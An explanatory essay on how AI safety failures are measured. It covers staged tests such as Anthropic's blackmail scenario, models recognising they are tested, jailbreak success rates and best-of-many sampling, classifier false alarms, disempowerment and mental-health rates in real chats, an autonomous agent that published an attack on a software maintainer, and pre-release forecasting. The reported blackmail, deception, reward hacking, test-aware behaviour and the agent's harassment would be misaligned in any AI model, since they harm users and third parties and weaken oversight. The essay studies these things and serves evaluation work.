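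Suppose two models, A and B, are equally prone to failure overall. Each model's failure rate varies by scenario, spread evenly from 0% to 40%, and the two models' rates are unrelated. A tester drafts 20 scenarios, measures A's rate on each perfectly, and keeps the one where A fails most often. On that scenario, A's rate will average about 38% (40% × 20/21), while B's will average 20%. A will look almost twice as bad as B, and running the scenario more times won't correct this.

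Real models' weaknesses overlap, so the gap would usually be smaller. Anthropic tuned its blackmail scenario against two Claude models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 also blackmailed in most runs. Tuning against Claude can't easily explain these failures, so they are better evidence of a widespread problem than Claude's own score.

A news story can then select from the results again. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate, at 79%. That was the lowest of the five models the article listed, but the same study included GPT-4o, at 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick, at zero. A reader of the article would have thought that every leading model resorted to blackmail at least three times out of four.

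Anecdotes lose details in a similar way. In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, which couldn't browse. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't check how strongly the researcher hinted at the lie.

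To compare models fairly, a tester can tune the scenario against a model that won't appear in the ranking, or search equally hard for failures in each model separately. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, takes the second approach and reports the effort required as its result. FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to get past them reliably. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A price is easier to relate to real attackers than a percentage, but it depends on the testers' skill and will fall as better methods spread.

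Even with equal effort, the format of the test can change how models rank. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently in the two formats. A claim that one model is safer than another therefore needs to specify the format.

### Models that recognise a test

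Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently once it recognises a test, its failure rate in the test may be a poor guide to what it does with real users.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how recognisable tests are. They collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 from real ChatGPT use and from six groups of traditional tests, then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from real use or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every group of tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real ones.

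The groups included mathematics problems and programming tasks as well as scenarios designed to bring out scheming, so a melodramatic plot isn't the only thing that can reveal a test. Judging by its reasoning, the detector relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from people who were informally trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

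This could badly distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it classifies as real use and in none of those it classifies as tests. If its classifications matched the detector's labels, a traditional test would show a failure rate of at most 0.11%, while the rate in real use would be 9.5%.

But a model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily do so while working. Summerfield and colleagues made this objection to an earlier experiment of the same type. They wrote that being able to sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't enable a program to detect whether its own computer is indoors.

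Williams and colleagues also measured what GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning without being asked. One monitor looked for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone was overseeing or grading it. The table gives the share of transcripts for real use and four of the six groups of tests. (Reward hacking is cheating to satisfy a scoring system without doing the task properly.)

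| Source of transcripts | Detector says "test" | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming scenarios | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

The mathematics row supports Summerfield and colleagues' objection. The detector correctly identified nearly all of these transcripts as tests, but GPT-5.2 hardly ever reasoned about its graders while solving the problems. In the scheming scenarios, however, more than a quarter of the time it wrote that it was in a test, about 1,500 times as often as in real use. The true rate of awareness may be higher, since a model can presumably recognise a test without saying so.

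In Anthropic's 2025 study, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real. According to a researcher quoted by thezvi, the model blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If that conclusion made it blackmail less often, the contrived scenario understated the danger.

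The experiment doesn't prove that believing the situation is real makes the model more likely to blackmail, because the model reached its own conclusion in each run instead of being randomly assigned one. A model already heading towards blackmail might have been more likely to describe the situation as real, since blackmail makes little sense in a test. Telling the model in some runs that the situation is real, and in others that it is a test, would give better evidence of cause, as long as the model believes what it is told.

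Awareness can also raise a failure rate. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may supply the ending that seems to fit the story, or may decide that nothing it does can hurt anyone. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's admission that its prompts placed many important facts right next to each other, which Anthropic likened to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun shown in a play must later be fired. Mentioning an affair and an imminent replacement in the same small inbox gives the model a broad hint. The 55% and 6.5% figures suggest that awareness lowered Claude Opus 4's failure rate more than it raised it, but the opposite could easily be true for another model or scenario.

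A tester can run a detector on the test transcripts and on some real ones, and report how often it flags each set as tests. It also helps to report separate failure rates for runs in which the model says it is being tested and runs in which it doesn't, and to compare an obvious version of the scenario with a more natural one. Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test isn't enough, because in the scheming scenarios that would have removed about a quarter of the transcripts, and the detector would still have recognised nearly all the rest as tests.

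Tests built from real conversations have much less of this problem. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new responses to real conversation histories, the detector labelled 5.12% of the results as tests, almost the same share as in real use. But few real conversations contain the rare temptations that worst-case testers want to study.

### Percentages that don't compare

Red teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that they got a model to carry out. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. In practice, the tests must match in their definition of success, harmful requests, number of attempts and attack conditions, and the judge's errors must be similar in both.

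A difference in the number of attempts can by itself make one attack look better than another. A published study reported that its attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for a rival method. But the study judged its own method by the most harmful of 392 answers to each request, and the rival by a single answer. If each attempt has even a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 attempts will produce at least one 98% of the time (1 − 0.99^392). The comparison therefore can't show which method is better.

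Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests to another Llama 2 model, using no special method. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that made the model's answers very random, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published methods had scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. Repeated attempts may therefore explain much of the success that had seemed to come from clever methods.

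Some test requests may also not break the rules they are meant to break. One widely used set had ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly violated them, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A model that helpfully answered all ten would still have had a failure rate of 100%.

Judges cause a subtler problem, because they may make more mistakes about one model than about another. If the true failure rate is α, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

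measured rate = (share of real failures it catches × α) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − α))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both truly fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless answers. For the second model, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of harmless answers. The judge's most common mistake is therefore missing failures in the first model and flagging harmless answers in the second. Researchers found a similar problem in practice with Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive way of answering safely that their judges often mistook for a harmful answer.

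The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists rates of 1.4% for chemical misuse, 2.9% for biological misuse and 0.8% for reward hacking for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The misuse rates are the chance that an attack gets past the safeguards in one attempt. The reward-hacking rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Because these rates measure different things, they don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely to help with a chemical weapon than to cheat.

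An average over scenarios also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, and so would a model that cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. A developer could probably fix the concentrated problem more easily, but a user whose work resembled the bad scenario would encounter cheating much more often than the average suggests.

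People quickly lose track of what a percentage is a percentage of. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% "of scenarios". There were only 25 scenarios, and 0.8% of 25 is a fifth of one scenario, so the figure can't be a share of scenarios.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models for prizes. In the one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. Each user message counts as one attempt, so a long conversation contains many. Success rates by model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

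The same competition gives very different failure rates depending on what is counted. Only 2.8% of messages broke a model, but 26% of participants (1,179 people) broke one at least once, and all 24 ranked models broke. The successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, so the outcome depended heavily on who wrote the messages. None of these rates measures how often models fail for ordinary users, who aren't competing for prizes.

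The summary of a talk by Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives an attack success rate of 100% for an earlier Gray Swan competition, but also one violation every 25 chats, or 4%. Both can be true, since the first is presumably the share of targets that somebody eventually broke and the second is the rate per conversation.

Developers' own reports are no easier to compare. VentureBeat described how four companies test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic published tests of four ways of using the model, some with up to 200 attempts. OpenAI published a single score for one way of using GPT-5.5, and Google published no such test for its Gemini 3 models. A company that tests harder and publishes more tends to report worse numbers, which is a good reason not to rank companies by them.

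A low attack success rate isn't necessarily good, because a model that refused every request would score zero. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also checks whether models answer harmless requests. A model could therefore rank differently on that index than it does by attack success rate in a competition, without either result being wrong.

A model's name doesn't fully identify the system that was tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. An early version with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off rarely refused requests about evading safety screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all, and versions with the full production safeguards had refused them throughout.

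Results can also change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses to a fixed set of biology questions. The share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. If one model was tested in October and another in November, the difference between their scores might partly reflect the test dates.

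### What a report should state

To weigh a staged failure, a reader needs to know:

- whether the authors claim that the failure can happen, that it happens at some rate in the test, or that it happens at some rate in real use
- what counted as a failure, and whether the rate is per message, conversation, run, scenario or participant
- where the inputs came from, and how they differ from what users send
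- how many scenarios, revisions and attempts the search took, and which models the testers tuned against
- how many fresh runs they made of the final version, with the margin of error
- what happened in the control runs and when they relaxed the scenario
- how often the judge was wrong, separately for each model
- how often the model stated or could recognise that it was in a test, and how often it failed when it did and didn't state this
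- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards and tools, and on what dates

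## Measuring how often failures occur in real use

To find out how often users encounter a failure, a developer has to count failures in real conversations. This is hard because the conversations are private, far too numerous for people to read, and nearly all harmless. Anthropic and OpenAI have still published counts for several kinds of harm. There is much less public evidence about AI agents, and most of it consists of single incidents.

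### Counting failures in private conversations

To measure how often a failure occurs, a developer starts with a random sample, in which every conversation has the same chance of being selected. If one conversation in 10,000 contains the failure, a sample of 10,000 may well contain no cases, but a sample of a million will contain about 100. That is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%, as long as the developer can recognise the cases.

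User-rated conversations are easier to study because giving a Claude conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down also shares its text with Anthropic. But people tend to rate what stands out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a filter to pick out conversations that might involve a certain kind of harm, and applied it to both rated and randomly chosen conversations. It kept about 22% of the rated conversations and 7% of the random ones.

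A model then reads the sample so that people don't have to. Anthropic's tool for this, formerly called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, asks Claude a researcher's question about each conversation. The researcher sees only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce categories that misrepresent the conversations, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. Outside researchers who used the tool in spring 2026 first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

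Researchers usually check a model's ratings against human labels, as they do for the judge models in worst-case tests. In Sharma and colleagues' study, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Human labels are also an imperfect standard, because raters disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's answers to distressed users were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

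The developer also has to choose what unit to count. Counting single messages works for a failure that one answer can contain, such as a slur, but works badly for harm that builds up over many messages, which is the subject of OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Each answer in a long conversation might look acceptable while the whole exchange leads a user deeper into a delusion. Counting whole conversations can detect this, but it will still miss a pattern spread over several weeks of separate chats.

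A developer can also miss failures because it isn't looking for them. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at one time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore didn't see how many disturbing conversations there were.

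*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find failures that nobody has defined in advance. A reasoning model infers from users' responses whether the system did something wrong. This method should work best for failures that annoy users. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, users gave more thumbs-ups than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for the harms being studied, so their reactions would have been a poor warning.

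### The false-alarm problem

When failures are rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, and a classifier catches 90% of these conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million conversations, 100 will contain failures, and the classifier will flag 90 of them. It will also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 clean conversations, so only about 8% of its roughly 1,090 flags will be right.

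In general,

share of flags that are right = (catch rate × true rate) / (catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

The table applies the same classifier to a million conversations at four different true rates.

| True rate per conversation | Real cases | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
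| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The number of flags is also a poor measure of progress. If a developer cut the true rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, flags per million would fall only from 1,090 to 1,009. A rate like the 0.02% that Meta reported for sexual responses to minors could in principle be entirely false alarms, if the detector wrongly flagged one clean response in 5,000.

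A developer who knows both error rates can correct the count:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.01%, which is correct. But if the developer had estimated the false-alarm rate at 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the result would be negative. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 380,000 clean conversations.

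Reading some of the flagged conversations takes much less work. If people read 500 of them chosen at random and found 41 real cases, the share of correct flags would be between 6% and 11%. The developer multiplies this share by the flag rate and divides by the catch rate, which puts the true rate between about 1 in 13,500 and 1 in 7,600. The catch rate is harder to check because the ten missed cases are scattered among nearly a million conversations the classifier did not flag.

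Checking the conversations a classifier flags also means reading private conversations, often the most sensitive ones. A developer that rules this out can validate its classifier on conversations that users have chosen to share, but these may differ from ordinary traffic in ways that affect the classifier's error rates.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and two other research groups, wanted to know how often talking to an AI might undermine people's own judgment. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, value judgments aren't authentically the person's own, or actions conflict with the person's values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for each of these:

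- **Reality distortion** occurs when the AI might give a user false beliefs. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
- **Value-judgment distortion** occurs when a user hands moral judgments over to the AI. In a severe case, the user does so systematically and trusts only the AI's ethical guidance.
- **Action distortion** occurs when a user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the AI. In a severe case, the user does this with many decisions in different areas of life.

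The team randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out those with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on every scale. The table combines the severe rates from Anthropic's summary of the study with approximate values from its chart.

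| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value-judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

All the rates are per conversation, and one conversation can appear in more than one row. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality-distortion potential if it failed at the same rate. That assumption is doubtful, because they expect rates to vary substantially between companies, whose models behave differently and attract different users.

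The rate of 1 in 1,300 comes from about 1,140 conversations, so sampling error is small, and a 95% interval would be about 0.072% to 0.080%. Errors by the classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, are a much bigger source of doubt. The 1,140 conversations are about 1% of those it rated, so if it wrongly rated one in 100 as severe, the whole figure could consist of false alarms. The check against 50 hand-labelled conversations is too small to rule this out. Those 50 also came from user-rated chats, and the team had deliberately included extra severe cases.

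Rating errors of a single level could also matter. Claude Opus 4.5 rated about 6,000 conversations as moderate for reality distortion. If 6,000 conversations really were moderate and it had rated a tenth of them severe, those errors would make up 600 of the 1,140 conversations rated severe. Some severe conversations would also have been rated moderate, but there are fewer severe conversations to misrate.

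The descriptions of the flagged conversations suggest that many of the cases are real. Claude summarised the relevant behaviour in each conversation, and the tool grouped similar summaries and described each group, to avoid exposing individual users. In one group of severe cases, Claude agreed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against the user, treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, and used words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". These conversations often had 30 to 50 exchanges or more. In other conversations, Claude accepted that users were prophets or gods.

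The same method exposed some clear errors. One scale, meant to find people who treated Claude as an authority over them, also flagged many people who did the reverse and had Claude call them "Master". Some of the flagged conversations were about code and contained comments such as "Problem solved, my master". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates, and 1 in 1,300 is best read as a rough figure that could be much too high or much too low.

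#### Where the cases were

Personal topics had by far the highest rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% on healthcare and wellness, about 5% on society and culture, and less than 1% on software development. Anthropic's summary gives slightly higher figures for the personal topics, including 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle. Software accounted for about 40% of conversations, which lowered the overall average.

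An average like this can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose 8% of personal conversations and 0.5% of all others have the problem. If the share of personal conversations doubled from 5% to 10%, the overall rate would rise from about 0.9% to 1.25%, though the risk to a person asking about a relationship would stay the same.

Sharma and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they looked for a trend. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 user-rated ones from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Personal topics had become more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. The increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it could also have come from users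 growing more willing to confide in Claude, or from a change in who left ratings.

#### What "potential" leaves unproved

A rating of severe potential doesn't establish that anyone was harmed. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it, and so could disempower the patient, but most doctors presumably don't. Similarly, someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to a sister may send it word for word because it says exactly what they meant.

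The rating also can't show what would have happened without Claude. A man who already believes his neighbours are spying on him might have kept believing it, or found encouragement on a forum. To measure Claude's effect, researchers would need something like a randomised trial, which Sharma and colleagues recommend as future work.

They did look for signs that the potential had turned into actual disempowerment. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The two groups may overlap. Given the figures in the table, signs of actual harm appeared in about a tenth of the conversations with at least moderate reality-distortion potential, and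 in about 2% of those with at least moderate action-distortion potential.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice often don't come back to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but it assumes the classifier raises few false alarms, and they had only a handful of confirmed examples to check it against. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obviously wrong hits when they searched for those examples. This is somewhat reassuring, but at a rate of one in 2,000, even a few wrong hits would distort the result.

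### Mental-health crises among ChatGPT users

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It also reported how much a GPT-5 update had reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines. The last column shows 100% minus OpenAI's published compliance scores.

| Area | Users in a given week | Messages | Fall in bad responses in real use | Bad responses on hard tests |
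|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | from 73% to 8% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | from 23% to 9% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | from 50% to 3% |

The rate of possible psychosis or mania is seven times higher per user than per message, because people in crisis also send many messages that show no signs of it. The per-user suicide figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the per-message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

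Platformer calculated that, among ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, these percentages amounted to about 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million expressing suicidal intent, and 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy attachment. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so the same rates would have given higher totals. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed. It also said that it had to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. The estimate of 560,000 may therefore include an unknown number of people who were well, and it leaves out cases that the system missed.

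These rates measure distress among users, not failures by ChatGPT. The failure rate would be the share of messages that show a crisis multiplied by the share of those messages that ChatGPT answers badly. OpenAI reported how far the second share had fallen but not its starting value. If ChatGPT had originally mishandled 30% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania, a 65% reduction would leave about one bad response per 95,000 messages of all kinds. If it had mishandled 3%, the reduction would leave about one per 950,000.

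The hard tests can't show how often failures occur in real use. OpenAI built them from examples "adversarially selected for high likelihood of eliciting undesired responses", so that even its best models would make some mistakes and it could measure progress. It warns that the error rates on these tests, like those on the similar set in the GPT-5.5 system card, don't represent ordinary traffic. Anyone who multiplied 0.01% of messages by the 8% failure rate on the psychosis tests would be assuming that people in crisis usually write the kind of message that OpenAI chose for its difficulty.

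The tests also did not consistently predict the size of the improvement. On the psychosis tests, the failure rate fell by 89%, compared with an estimated 65% in real use. On the suicide tests, it fell by 61%, slightly less than the estimate for real use. Clinicians found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations. All these measurements point to an improvement, but a developer has to measure real use to know how much safer users have become.

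### Agents and the missing denominator

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered the project a small performance improvement. The code was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed the request. Willison (2026) reports that the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh for supposed prejudice.

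The account belonged to an AI agent, MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use a computer's tools and accounts on its own. Its anonymous operator later came forward, and Shambaugh published the operator's version of events in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator said most of their messages to it were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

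The agent's personality came from a short file in plain English. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it was right, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh noticed that the file was ordinary and contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break, and it produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have. But nobody can verify the operator's story, and there are no activity logs beyond what appeared on GitHub. The estimates come from one man, who was the target of the attack, though he also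 sets out the evidence against the explanation he favours.

If he is right, the incident shows that an agent outside a laboratory can attack someone who gets in its way, even when no researcher has closed off the alternatives. That weakens the argument that such behaviour appears only in contrived tests, though publishing an attack isn't the same as blackmail. The incident doesn't show how often this happens, because measuring that would require counting the occasions when an agent could have done the same thing and didn't. One attack per thousand rejected contributions would be a serious problem for volunteer programmers, but one per ten million would not. Nobody knows how many contributions from agents maintainers had rejected by February 2026, or how many agents had both a blog and permission to post on it.

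Lists of incidents don't show how often failures occur. The AI Incident Database entry for MJ Rathbun has six reports of a single event, so the number of reports partly reflects how interesting people found it. Even a long list of incidents would lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate. If the list doubled in a year, agents might have become worse, people might have been running twice as many of them, or victims might have become more willing to report. The list would also omit any harm by agents that nobody noticed.

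OpenAI has published figures on its own coding agents that come closer to a failure rate. IT Brief Australia reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal agent runs over five months. No real run triggered the highest level of alert, which covers serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert.

This puts moderate alerts somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, depending on what "tens of millions" means. Many of the alerts came from employees who were deliberately testing the agents, which inflates the count, so this isn't yet a failure rate. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as some they hadn't, but that is little evidence about misbehaviour that neither the monitor nor an employee noticed. OpenAI's staff using coding agents at work are also very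 different from an anonymous hobbyist who tells an agent to handle its own correspondence.

A failure rate measured for one agent may not apply to the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI then used those failures to build new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. A rate measured on shorter tasks wouldn't have covered these failures, because a model that persists for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

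### What the counts leave out

Every count of failures in real use excludes some traffic. Sharma and colleagues covered one week of consumer use of Claude.ai, which leaves out businesses that build Claude into their own products. They also removed users with malicious aims, because they didn't think Claude should empower them, so their rates don't cover misuse. In a test on user-rated conversations, their filter discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. If it did the same on the random sample, that alone would make the published rates slightly too low.

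Much of the harm happens after the conversation ends. A transcript may show Claude calling someone's husband a narcissist, but it won't show a divorce that followed, and the husband can't rate the conversation. The study also didn't link separate conversations by the same person, so it couldn't follow anyone who became gradually more dependent over several months.

The companies also decide which of their own models' failures to look for, how to define them and whether to publish the results. In the Claude study, one Claude model judged conversations with other Claude models. Some Claude models readily mislabelled transcripts in Lynch and colleagues' experiments, so a second judge from another developer would have been a useful check. Sharma and colleagues did publish their classification prompts, which lets other companies run the same measurement on their own traffic.

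Anthropic's 2026 pilot went a little further by letting groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR design their own studies of about 250,000 Claude conversations each and publish inconvenient findings. But the groups saw only aggregate results, and Anthropic altered or removed categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. The groups studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them, so the pilot didn't provide an outside check on the disempowerment rates. Such a check would be easy enough to propose, since the tool and the prompts exist.

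Readers can also mistake a rate per conversation for a rate per user. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, if every conversation carried the same risk, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have a 32% chance of at least one with severe reality-distortion potential. But the risk varies between users. A programmer who uses Claude only for code faces almost none, while someone who returns every night to the same story of persecution might account for dozens of cases. The share of users affected in a year could therefore be far below 32%.

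OpenAI counts users, but only for a week at a time. If 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, the share over a year could be as low as 0.15%, if they are the same people throughout, or as high as nearly 8%, if they are different people every week. If they are the same people, a small group would need sustained help. If they are different people, safeguards would need to work the first time a person mentions suicide.

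## Forecasting failure rates from real conversations before release

A developer that counts failures in real use learns about them only after users have run into them. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published a method called deployment simulation, which estimates failure rates before release by having the new model continue real conversations. When rates changed a lot, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly more often than deliberately hard prompts did. But overall they were no more accurate than assuming the new model would fail as often as the old one.

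### How the simulation works

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates while people are still using GPT-5.2. It draws a random sample of user messages from GPT-5.2 conversations and deletes everything after each one. If someone asked for a bread recipe, got one, and then asked how much flour to buy for 14 loaves, the conversation might end at the question about flour. GPT-5.4 then answers that question, with instructions and tools as close as possible to those in the real product.

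An automated auditor reads the new answers and looks for kinds of failure that nobody has defined yet. The researchers add any important ones to their list of known failures and write a judge model prompt for each item. They then freeze these prompts, since a change in the judge could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model. The forecast is the share of answers that the judge flags, which OpenAI can publish and consider when deciding whether to release the model. After release, the researchers run the same judge on real conversations with the new model to see how accurate the forecast was.

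In the notation of Williams and colleagues, *r*(X → Y) is the failure rate when model X answers messages from conversations with model Y, and *r*(X) is X's failure rate in real use. The forecast assumes that

*r*(X) ≈ *r*(X → Y)

This can go wrong if people send the new model different messages, or if the replay differs from the real product.

The replay also covers only one answer per conversation. If a new model tended to draw users into a delusion over 30 messages, the simulation could easily miss it, because the old model wrote all the earlier answers. Simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments, though most of the tracked failures can occur in a single answer.

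The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the others were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about the results of a tool. The researchers excluded conversations with attached files, as well as all conversations from business customers, OpenAI staff, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe ordinary text chats by consumers.

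### Comparing the forecasts with simpler methods

OpenAI already used the hard prompts in its system cards to compare models before release. The prompts cover nine categories of disallowed content, so three releases give 27 cases in which to compare them with the simulation. The failure rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts did so in seven.

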